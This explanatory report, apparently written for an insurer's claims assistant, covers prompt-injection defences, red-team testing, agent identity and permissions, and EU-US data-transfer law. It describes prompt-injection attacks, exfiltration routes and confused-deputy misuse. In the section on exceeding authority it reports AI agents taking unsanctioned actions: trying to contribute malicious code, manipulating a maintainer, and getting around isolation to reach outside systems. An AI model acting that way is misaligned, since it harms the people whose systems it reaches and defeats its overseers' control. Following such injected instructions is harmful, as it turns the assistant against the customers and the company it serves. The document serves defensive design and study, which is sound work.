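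CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns this into a working system. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes the plan as a short Python program, and the quarantined model handles the untrusted data. The privileged model writes this program from the user's request alone. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and can check that record against a policy before any tool runs.

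Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to draft a reply to a customer. The program might read the email, have the quarantined model extract the claim number, fetch the claim file, have the quarantined model write a reply, and then save the reply as a draft. If the email contains an instruction to pay €100, no payment is made, because the program has no payment step and the quarantined model can't add one.

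CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which steps run, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data that passes through them. A thief could put somebody else's claim number in the email, and the program would fetch the wrong file. To stop that, the insurer needs a policy that the claim must belong to the verified sender. *Language-Based Agent Control* points out that CaMeL without policies doesn't check data. CaMeL also wouldn't stop a dishonest repair invoice from biasing the wording of a draft (T4), since writing the draft is a legitimate step.

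The design suits tasks where the user knows in advance what should happen, which is often not the case with customer email. Somebody has to read a refund request before deciding whether to pay it. The program could include the rule "if this is a valid refund request, pay it", but then the payment would depend on the quarantined model's answer, which an attacker could control through the email. For payments, the insurer would need a check that doesn't rely on the email, such as whether its own records show an unpaid amount.

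According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL is much more secure than prompt-based defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested CaMeL and other defences in the same set-up, found CaMeL significantly slower than the lightweight ones, though the delay matters little for letters that a handler will read an hour later.

Results were worse in *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" gate on agents that run commands on a computer. The gate left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges for each task, cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The paper rightly limits these findings to its own adaptations, but a supplier's product will also be an adaptation, so the insurer shouldn't give it credit for using the name of a published defence.

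A threat model should also cover whether any AI model can loosen the rules while the system runs. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that Progent uses a language model to update its policy at each step. Ordinary code then enforces the policy faithfully, but an attacker who can influence the language model may not need to bypass that code.

### Labelling the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the labels before a tool runs. *SPA* (2026) describes two labels. The confidentiality label records how secret the data is, and checking it stops secrets from going to people who shouldn't have them. The integrity label records how far the organisation trusts the data's source, and checking it stops untrusted data from steering important actions.

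FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps one pair of labels for the agent's whole context. Each time something new enters, FIDES combines the labels:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the new item

The symbol ⊔ (join) means taking the more secret of the two confidentiality labels and the less trusted of the two integrity labels. A context that starts as public and trusted becomes confidential once the assistant opens a claims file, and untrusted once it reads a customer's email. If the refund tool requires a trusted context, ordinary code will then block the payment, whatever the model outputs.

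This holds only if the labels are right, including an "untrusted" label for the claims files, and if the policy covers every tool that can do harm.

The drawback is that labels only get stricter. Nearly every case the assistant handles combines a stranger's email with a confidential file, so after two steps the system would block every refund and external message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", in which everything carries every label and the labels stop being useful. It adds that agents sometimes have good reason to follow instructions in outside documents or release selected private data.

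The insurer would therefore have to write exceptions. For example, it could allow a refund if a handler approves it, or if the amount and the account both come from fields that only its own staff can edit. Each exception deserves as much scrutiny as the rule, because an attacker will look for one that is too broad.

A system would block less if it tried to work out which items in the model's context influenced the answer and applied only their labels, instead of the labels of everything in the context. Cai and Wen (2026) explain in *Ghost in the Agent* that this is hard because a model can restate text in new words, let it sway a decision without repeating it, or store it in memory for a later session. Their tool traced such influence better than FIDES in 400 test scenarios. Because it works offline, it could help the insurer investigate a strange refund but not prevent one.

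### The Rule of Two

A simpler approach needs no special software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

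An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

The claims assistant has all three, since it can pay refunds without approval. The insurer can't sensibly remove A or B, because the assistant would have nothing to do. The insurer can remove C by sending refunds to a handler for approval and making sure that drafts can't leak data when opened.

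Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, since C includes changing things as well as sending data out. An assistant that could pay refunds but had no way to leak data would not meet the definition of the trifecta, but it would still break the rule.

An attacker can then no longer complete the worst attacks unaided, however convincing the email. Meta acknowledges that people sometimes click through a warning without reading it, and that an injection can still put false statements in a reply. The rule also depends on identifying each agent's properties correctly. Suppose the insurer gave the refund tool only to a separate agent that reads claims files and never the mailbox. That agent appears to have only properties B and C, but the claims files contain outsiders' letters and invoices, so it has property A as well.

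### Closing the exits

Stolen data has to leave by some route, and a team can often close routes without understanding the attack. Google's defences for Gemini include removing risky formatting and suspicious web addresses from Gemini's output, and asking users to confirm some actions. The insurer could go further, because claims letters don't need web content. It could show drafts as plain text, so that no picture loads when a handler opens one, and run the assistant's software in a sandbox that can connect only to the model provider and the insurer's own systems.

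These limits work only if no permitted destination passes data on. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, and in the ReLeak attacks a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. The insurer should keep the list of permitted destinations very short and test the block.

Code can also inspect outgoing text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

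The attacker in that study was looking for secrets planted in the model's context, which are comparatively easy to search for because the defender knows what they are. Similarly, a filter can compare every account number in a draft with the one on the customer's own claim. It would have much more trouble recognising someone else's back injury if the draft described it in new words. These defences cause some false alarms and prevent the drafting tool from including links or pictures.

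### What to credit

A reviewer reading the insurer's threat model has to decide how much each defence changes the risk.

| Defence | Reasonable credit | What removes the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and marks in the prompt | Almost none against a deliberate attacker | Already weak when attackers adapt |
| Model training and instruction hierarchy | Attacks succeed less often | A new model version or a stronger attacker |
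| Input and output classifiers | Attacks succeed less often, if someone tested them with this model | Wording that looks like normal business |
| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | Email can't add or change steps | Plans that let the email decide, or missing data policies |
| Information-flow control | Untrusted or secret data can't reach the tools covered | Wrong labels or broad exceptions |
| Rule of Two | The worst attacks need a person's approval | Untrusted text in "internal" data, or careless approval |
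| Sandbox and outbound limits | Data can't leave by the closed routes | A permitted service that forwards data |
| Fixed limits in code | The loss has a maximum | Another route to the same tool |

The defences in the first three rows never justify marking a threat as "prevented", but they are still worth having. A drop from 31.5% to 0.08% means far fewer incidents to clean up, and a fraudster whose low-effort attack fails may move on to another target.

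The reviewer should insist more strongly on the other rows when the insurer can't undo the harm. Willison (2026), writing about a test in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any production system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The insurer can write off a €100 refund but can't take back a leaked medical report, so it needs a limit in code on where claims data can go, even with the most resistant model on the market.

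### What red-team evidence to ask for

Suppliers often cite tests in which no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. His attack contained no harmful request, and the agent reached the dangerous step while solving an ordinary problem.

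Even if all n independent attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 720 runs, that is about 0.4%, or one success in 240 attempts. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was different.

The insurer should therefore ask who attacked the system, what they knew and how long they had. The testers should know which defences are in place and change their attacks after each failure. They should attack the assistant with its real prompts, tools and filters, because testing the model alone leaves out most of what the insurer is approving. Some of the attackers should be AI systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

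Testers should report results separately for each harm, with the number of attempts. In CAISI's 2025 test, the average attack success rate over five malicious tasks was 57%, and it rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so the head of claims could learn very little from the average.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a long list of successful attacks can be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A longer list is therefore not necessarily better, and the red team's report should group attacks by how they work and give the number of groups.

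It should also include ordinary work done with the same settings. An assistant can avoid injection by refusing every email, so the insurer needs to know how many genuine claims its defences would delay.

Testing the limits enforced in code takes much less work, because the testers don't have to fool the model. They can assume the attacker already controls it, write the worst tool requests they can think of by hand, and send them straight to the surrounding software. One request might ask for a €101 refund, another for the 51st refund of the day, and others for a payment to an unknown account or a draft containing a picture from an outside server. If the software accepts any of these, the insurer has found an ordinary bug that it can fix and retest. It should repeat these checks whenever its own software changes, and repeat the attacks on the model whenever the provider changes the model.

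## Whose authority should the system act with, and what may it reach?

Code can refuse a €101 refund because it exceeds the limit, but the insurer still has to decide who may request one for €80. Access control normally uses authentication to establish who is making a request and authorisation to decide whether to allow it. An agent makes both harder because the claims assistant's requests all reach the claims database from the same program, whether they started with a handler, a customer's email or a mistake by the model.

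### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges. Nobody has to break into the program, because it already has permission to do what the other party isn't allowed to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with an agent that handles procurement approvals and vendor messages. To reduce friction, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly.

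The payment system in this story works as designed. It confirms that the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, but nothing checks where the request came from. A filter on the tool's messages might have caught this attack, but the payment system would still have accepted any other request the agent sent.

The claims assistant is in the same position because it can open the claims files and receives messages from customers. The estranged spouse who asks for a settlement letter (T2) can misuse that access without prompt injection.

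### Exceeding authority without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is trying to trick it. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a project maintainer into giving approval.

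The agents did this without escaping from their sandbox. In Bhushan's diagnosis, their "available capability was simply broader than [their] intended authority". Bhushan contrasts the institute's case with evaluations at OpenAI, where models got around isolation controls and reached other companies' systems. Anthropic reported that Claude models had also reached the internet from test set-ups run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

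Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the institute's runs, but that figure is weak evidence of how a claims assistant would behave, because the institute had given its agents a hacking task. The gap between what permissions allow and what people intend is more relevant. In every workplace, people follow rules that no software enforces. Claims handlers, for example, know not to look up their neighbours' accidents. If the insurer wants the assistant to follow such a rule, it should write the rule into the assistant's permissions.

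### Three ways to give an agent authority

The quickest way to connect an assistant is through a shared service account, a single login that it uses for everyone. The account needs enough access to serve all 200 handlers, so each handler can reach whatever any of them needs through the assistant. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an invoice agent with broad write access. A prompt injection makes the agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared account.

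Alternatively, the assistant can act as the handler using it, with their login and permissions. A motor handler then can't use it to read injury claims. But the assistant also gets permission to do things it doesn't need to do, such as changing a customer's bank details, and the log records everything it does under the handler's name. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, and object that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

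The third design gives the assistant its own identity and a fixed set of rights. When it works for a handler, it may do only what both of them may do:

effective rights = assistant's rights ∩ handler's rights

The symbol ∩ (intersection) means whatever is in both sets. For a motor handler who can approve settlements of up to €5,000, the three designs might compare like this:

| | Shared account | Acting as the handler | Separate identity with intersection |
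|---|---|---|---|
| Read motor claims | yes | yes | yes |
| Read injury claims | yes | no | no |
| Change bank details | no | yes | no |
| Pay money | refunds up to €100 | settlements up to €5,000 | refunds up to €100 |
| Identity in the log | assistant | handler | both |

The separate identity is the best of these options, and both NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend one. But it doesn't eliminate the confused deputy problem. The handler and the assistant are both allowed to read thousands of motor claims, so an attacker whose email the assistant reads while helping this handler could still reach all of them. The insurer should add a third set to the intersection, containing only what the current task needs. For a reply to one customer, that is usually one claim.

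Often no handler is present whose rights could limit the assistant's. When the assistant sorts an email that arrives at night, for example, it has only its own rights. The customer who wrote the email hasn't logged in, and a sender's address is weak proof of identity. The assistant's own rights should therefore be much narrower than those it can use when a handler is present. The insurer's current design lets the assistant pay refunds, one of its most dangerous powers, without a handler.

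The details of agent identity are still unsettled. The Coalition's paper recommends one identity that lasts for an agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running copy. It tells companies to eliminate shared accounts, yet allows a "crew" of cooperating agents to share one. The insurer has one agent, so it can avoid that exception.

The Coalition also suggests tying an agent's identity to a signed record of its code and model, so that a company can block the agent if someone swaps either. The insurer can do this for its own software but not for the rented model, which it cannot verify.

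### A delegated request, step by step

Suppose a motor claims handler opens claim 4711 and asks the assistant to draft a reply to the customer. The Coalition for Secure AI follows an invoice agent from login to log entry, and this example can follow the same sequence.

1. The handler signs in through the company's normal login, and the assistant's software authenticates separately with its own certificate. A fixed API key, which is a password for programs, would be weaker. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it.

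2. The assistant's software sends the handler's login token to the insurer's identity server and exchanges it for a new one. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that other systems accept as evidence of certain rights. The new token names the handler as the subject and the assistant as the actor, so every system that receives it can tell who is acting for whom.

3. The identity server limits what the token permits, which is its scope. Tokens in OAuth, the most common standard for this, traditionally carry broad labels such as "read claims". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow this to "read claim 4711 and save one draft". The claim number should come from the handler's screen. If the model supplied it, a hostile email could influence the scope.

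4. The server gives the token a short life. The Coalition recommends seconds to minutes. The server can also make the token valid for a single receiving system and tie it to the assistant's private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

5. The claims database checks the token at every call, including its expiry, its scope and both identities. If the model then tries to open claim 4712, the database refuses, whatever the email said. A payment needs further conditions. In the Coalition's example, the invoice agent may pay only if it is acting for an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

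6. The software logs both identities, the record, the action, the decision and the version of the policy behind it. A shared reference number links all the steps of one task. With such a log, the insurer could find out which handler's session led to a refund (T7), although it would still need the stored context to work out why the model asked for it.

The model never needs the token, so the surrounding software should attach it to each call and keep it out of the model's context. If the token were in the context, a hostile email could get the model to copy it into a draft.

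A short-lived token can still work for a few minutes after its user loses access. If the server issues a five-minute token at 9:59 and the insurer dismisses the handler at 10:00, the token works until 10:04 unless the database also checks a list of cancelled tokens. That delay is tolerable for a claims letter, but the extra check is worth having for large payments.

NIST considers the essential parts of this available today. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, is more cautious and says the identity systems agents depend on are still maturing in use and deployment. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could identify agents, authorise them, link them to users, log their actions and track their data.

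That draft concept paper left open how to establish least privilege, meaning only the access that a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also left open how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie a person's approval to that action. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still being planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for November.

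A supplier can therefore say that its product supports OAuth without taking most of the steps above. The insurer should ask for a demonstration in which a handler with limited rights requests a forbidden file through the assistant and the database itself rejects the request.

### What search may put in front of the model

Document search needs separate treatment, and NIST's proposed project leaves retrieval-augmented generation out of its scope. The model may repeat any passage in its context to the user, so the software has to remove passages the user isn't allowed to see before the model reads them.

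A search index typically holds a copy of each passage and can also store a list of the people or groups who may read it. When a handler asks a question, the software can discard the passages that the handler may not open and then rank the rest. It could also rank all the passages first and then filter the ten best matches. The second method is safe as long as the filtering happens before the model receives any passages, but the handler may get no results if all ten belong to another team.

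The permission lists in the index are copies that go out of date. Suppose the index updates at 2 a.m. each day and a handler leaves the injury team at 9 a.m. The claims system blocks the handler from injury files immediately, but the assistant can go on quoting them to the handler for another 17 hours. The insurer can prevent this by having the software check the handler's current permissions in the claims system for each selected passage just before adding it to the context. Ten passages require ten extra lookups, which is a small amount of extra work to protect medical data.

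Summaries, cached answers and logs are copies too. In one of the Coalition's failure scenarios, an analytics agent reuses one client's prompts and intermediate data in another client's work. If the assistant stores a summary of an injury claim, the summary needs the same restrictions as the medical report it came from.

Filtering by permission doesn't help when the permissions are too generous. A spreadsheet of settlements might sit for years in a folder that all employees can open, and cause no harm because hardly anyone knows it exists. A search assistant will find it as soon as someone asks a related question, and the filter will let it through because the employee has access.

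The insurer should look for such files before launch, for example by searching for "diagnosis" or "salary" from an ordinary handler's account. It should also connect the assistant only to the claims system, not to the company's shared drives. If all 200 handlers can open every claim, limiting the assistant's rights to those the handler also has achieves very little until the insurer narrows the handlers' access as well.

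Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several records, and whether the user may see the result. A handler may have good reason to open any one of 50 injury claims, but a list of everyone in town with a back injury is more sensitive than any single claim. The assistant doesn't need such lists to answer letters, so its search tool should return one claim at a time.

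The handler's rights also aren't enough for a draft, because someone else will read it. In a liability claim, the handler may read the injured person's medical report, but the policyholder who caused the accident normally has no business seeing it. For text that leaves the company, the intersection should therefore include the recipient:

rights for a draft = assistant's rights ∩ handler's rights ∩ recipient's rights

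This check would also catch the file of another customer with the same name (T3) if the software compares claim numbers rather than names. It helps against a forged sender address (T2) only if the insurer verifies the sender. A spouse who can log in to the customer's real mailbox would still pass the check, so the insurer might send medical documents only through a customer portal with its own login.

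### Tools and connections

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. The version matters because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name.

How the insurer builds each tool matters just as much. A general database tool would let the model write any query, while much less can go wrong with a tool that takes a claim number and returns that claim. The refund tool should accept only a claim number and an amount, and look up the bank account itself, so that the model cannot choose who gets the money.

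The search tool should use a read-only database account. This protects the claims records from changes but does not keep them confidential. For this reason, the Coalition treats read-only access to sensitive data as high risk, even for a simple agent.

Many products connect agents to outside tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for finding and using them. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, so the token exchange described above fits it well. But a connected server may later add a tool that nobody at the insurer has reviewed, so the assistant's software should ignore any tool that isn't on the approved list.

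The software also shouldn't forward the handler's original login token to a tool's server, which could then use it elsewhere in the handler's name. It should exchange the token for a narrower one for each server. If the service that checks permissions stops working, the Coalition wants highly capable agents to halt or hand over to a person. At the insurer, handlers would write their own letters until the service was restored.

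MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST warns that an agent could ask for a password this way and then impersonate the user. The protocol advises against using elicitation to request sensitive information, but the insurer should also tell its handlers never to type a password into the assistant.

### Stored tokens and the Vercel breach

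An attacker who steals a valid token doesn't need to fool a model. The security firm Trend Micro traces a breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications, to password-stealing malware that infected another company, Context.ai, in about February 2026. The attackers used Context.ai's compromised OAuth tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they exposed environment variables (settings that often contain keys and passwords) for a reportedly limited number of customer projects. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April.

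A diagram of Vercel's own software might not have included Context.ai. The insurer should therefore list every outside company that holds a token for its systems, including suppliers that employees connected themselves, and record what each token permits and when it expires.

Expiring tokens offer less protection than they seem to, because software often keeps a second, longer-lived credential to renew them without asking the user to log in again, and malware can steal that too. Tying tokens to a private key that never leaves protected hardware makes theft harder, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the key there. The insurer also needs a quick way to cancel a supplier's access, and should practise using it.

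Many leaks have simpler causes. NIST reports that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which the insurer could use as a checklist for its suppliers.

### Chains of agents

When one agent passes work to another, the Coalition recommends that the permissions shrink at each step and never exceed those of the person who started the task. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that scores claims for fraud. Even if the assistant can read a whole motor claim, it should pass on a token that covers only the amount, the dates and the repair firm. When the handler's session ends, both agents should lose their access.

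Two agents can still do together what neither is allowed to do alone. If one can read medical reports and the other can send email, a message between them is enough to leak a report. The insurer should therefore check the combined powers of any agents that can exchange messages. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises that agents should never be able to change their own privileges, and that any delegation of work should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

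### Human approval

Companies often fill the remaining gaps by asking a person to approve the agent's actions. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It supports this warning by analogy with a known attack in which criminals send a victim repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one. The attack shows that people can be worn down, but NIST gives no figures for how often employees wrongly approve an agent's requests.

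The number of approval requests depends on which actions the insurer decides need approval. If a handler works on 30 cases a day and the assistant asks permission for ten lookups in each, the handler gets 300 requests a day and will soon stop reading them. If only refunds need approval, the ceiling of 50 refunds a day means each handler gets, on average, at most one request every four working days. Ordinary code can approve or refuse the lookups, because the rule for them is simple.

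Under the Australian guidance, the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. The guidance suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also proposes requiring several agents to agree on moderately risky actions, but this gives less protection than it appears to, because one malicious email may mislead every agent that uses the same model.

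The refund screen should show the approver the amount owed, the account on file and any earlier refunds, all taken directly from the insurer's records. It shouldn't lead with the model's explanation, which a hostile email may have shaped. Each approval should cover only a single claim, amount and account, so that any change requires a new approval.

Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan at the start, which NIST mentions as a way to reduce approval fatigue. This works for predictable tasks, but with customer email the handler would often approve the plan before anyone knows what the email asks for, so a payment should still need its own approval.

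Approval also does not stop a dishonest handler from asking the assistant for a refund and then approving it. The insurer could have a second person check a random sample of refunds, plus every refund it can identify as going to a handler's relatives.

During the pilot, the insurer can measure how well its handlers catch faulty refund requests. It could add 100 of them to the queue over several weeks, with realistic errors such as a payment the customer has already received. If handlers approve 20, the threat model should assume that their approval stops about 80% of such errors, and a smaller share of frauds designed to look legitimate.

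### What the claims assistant may do

The insurer can start the pilot with almost no permissions, log every request that the software refuses, and add a permission only when real cases need it. This is a practical answer to NIST's question about agents whose needs nobody can predict. The result might look like this:

| Resource or action | With no handler signed in | For a signed-in handler | Limit outside the model |
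|---|---|---|---|
| Claims mailbox | Read new messages | Read messages about the open claim | No sending or deleting |
| Claim status and letters | The one claim that matches a verified sender | The open claim, if the handler may read it | Database checks the claim number at every call |
| Medical reports | No access | The open claim, for injury handlers only | No use in drafts to people without a right to them |
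| Bank details | No access | No access | Refund tool looks up the account |
| Drafts | Save | Save | Only a handler can send |
| Refunds | None | Propose up to €100 | Handler approves; account on file; 50 a day |
| Claims records | No changes | No changes | Read-only database account |
| Logs | No access | No access | Surrounding software writes them |
| Tools and permissions | No changes | No changes | System owner approves any change |

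The assistant can no longer pay refunds by itself, which is the biggest change from the original design. If the head of claims wants automatic refunds back, the insurer could allow them where its own records already show that it owes the customer a refund. An email could then trigger a payment earlier than planned, but it couldn't create a debt or determine which account receives the money.

These permissions greatly reduce what a fraudster can gain from T1, T2 and T3. They do little about the doctored repair invoice (T4), because the invoice belongs to the claim the handler has opened, and nothing about a confident mistake over insurance cover (T5). They also reduce the amount of data sent to the US provider. Apart from what customers put in their own emails, medical reports still go there, but only when an injury handler asks for help with a claim.

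## Which laws limit where the system's data may go?

Before the pilot, the insurer has to know whether it can legally send customers' emails and medical reports to a US company. People discussing this often confuse three terms.

Data residency is a requirement or promise to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a specified place. Data sovereignty concerns which state's law can compel access to data, wherever it is stored. Data localisation is a legal duty to keep data in a particular country.

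If the US provider promises to keep the insurer's data in Frankfurt, that settles residency but not sovereignty, because a US court may still be able to order the provider to hand the data over. Localisation isn't an issue here, because no general German or EU law requires the insurer to keep claims files in Germany.

A German hosting company that keeps its backups in Switzerland, by contrast, would break a "Germany only" clause in its contract, and Swiss courts could order access to the backups. EU privacy law would not require extra safeguards for the transfer, because the European Commission accepts Switzerland's data protection as adequate.

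### What counts as a transfer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if the sender meets the conditions in Chapter V. It doesn't require companies to store the data in the EU, though many people believe it does. Chapter V can apply even if a company stores everything in Frankfurt, because it can transfer data without moving the stored copy.

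The GDPR never defines a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has supplied a definition. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three criteria, and a transfer has to meet all of them:

1. The GDPR applies to the exporter's processing of the data.
2. The exporter sends the data, or makes it available, to a separate organisation, the importer.
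3. The importer is outside the EEA, even if the GDPR applies to it too.

Making data available includes giving someone an account or accepting a request for remote access. It is enough for a support engineer abroad to see the data on a screen. Applied to the claims assistant, the EDPB's examples come out like this:

| Situation | Transfer? |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends an email to the provider's servers in the US | Yes |
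| A US provider with no EU establishment stores the data in Frankfurt, and its US staff access it for support | Yes |
| The provider's Irish subsidiary passes requests on to its US parent | Yes, with the subsidiary as exporter |
| The Irish subsidiary processes the data only in the EU, and nobody outside can see it | No, unless it hands data to a foreign authority |
| A handler on a business trip to New York opens a claim on a work laptop | No, because the handler is part of the insurer |

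Using the Irish subsidiary that keeps everything in the EU spares the insurer the paperwork of Chapter V, but the insurer may still only use processors (companies that handle data on its behalf) that offer sufficient guarantees. The EDPB warns that a processor's reliability "may be in doubt" if foreign law could stop it from meeting its obligations, and expects the processor's client to assess this before signing. If the subsidiary handed over data against the insurer's instructions, it would become legally responsible for that disclosure in its own right, but a customer's medical report could already be in a foreign case file.

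### Adequacy, standard clauses and the transfer assessment

A transfer needs a legal tool. The easiest is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The decision on the US covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the insurer should look up its provider on the US Department of Commerce's list, using the exact company name in the contract.

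Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote and the parties may not weaken. The current set dates from 2021 and has a module for each combination of roles. The insurer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, so it would sign the module for a controller sending data to a processor. The GDPR also has exceptions for specific situations, such as booking a hotel abroad, but they don't suit a system that sends data all day.

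A contract between two companies doesn't bind a foreign intelligence agency. The exporter must therefore also assess whether the clauses give essentially equivalent protection in practice, or whether it needs supplementary measures. For the claims assistant, this transfer assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. List the data that goes to the provider, and every subcontractor that can see it.
2. Find out which laws let authorities demand that data from those companies, and how the authorities use them.
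3. If those powers go further than EU law tolerates, look for a measure that closes the gap, such as encryption with a key that the provider never holds.
4. Write down the conclusion, and repeat the exercise when the law or the service changes.

A hosted language model makes step 3 difficult because it normally has to process readable text. In its recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB could not think of an effective technical measure for cloud providers that need unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. Almost everything therefore depends on step 2, and on whether US surveillance law is acceptable.

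Since 2023, companies that use standard contractual clauses to send European data to the US have been able to rely on the European Commission's analysis of US safeguards on government access. The Commission analysed these safeguards for the Data Privacy Framework, but they apply whichever transfer tool a company uses. The framework and the clauses could therefore both fail as a basis for transfers if the safeguards prove inadequate.

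### The Data Privacy Framework in late 2026

The framework is the third arrangement of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The court cited US surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies for Europeans. The Commission adopted the current decision in July 2023, and it was still valid in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

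Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US data transfer framework. The court refused on 3 September 2025. SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* reports the court's findings that the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, has enough safeguards for its independence and that its judges can be removed only for valid reasons.

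Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges don't make it independent.
- The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law".
- US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and the General Court was wrong to accept judicial review afterwards as enough.
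- The US president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

The appeal was still pending in November. Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that the General Court judged the decision on the situation when the Commission adopted it. A lot has happened since then, so a win for the Commission wouldn't end the uncertainty.

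On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC is the main body that enforces companies' promises under the framework. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Anu Talus (2026) pointed out to the European Commission that its adequacy decision explicitly relies on the protection from dismissal that the ruling removed, and asked it to assess the consequences.

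Schrems's campaign group, noyb, went much further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), which counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and declares that the framework's entire structure has collapsed. Legally, the framework still stands, because the decision binds everyone until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. Schrems had not filed a new case by 19 November.

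Officials on both sides told a conference that month that the ruling doesn't threaten the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC remains "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. He may well be right, but EU law also requires the supervisor to be independent. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that a president's power to dismiss commissioners at will rules out independence comparable to the European standard.

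The review court is also disputed. According to noyb, the court is part of the US executive, and its independence depends on an executive order that the president can change at any moment. The IAPP opinion piece *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* disputes that the ruling ends the redress the court provides.

The reason for an annulment would matter to the insurer as much as the annulment itself. If the Court of Justice objected only to the FTC, standard clauses would probably still work, because they rely on other institutions for enforcement. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible, made this point at the conference. If the court objected to US surveillance or to the review court, every transfer assessment based on the Commission's analysis would lose its main support. All four of Latombe's grounds are of this second kind,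 so standard clauses would be a weak fallback if he won the case now before the court.

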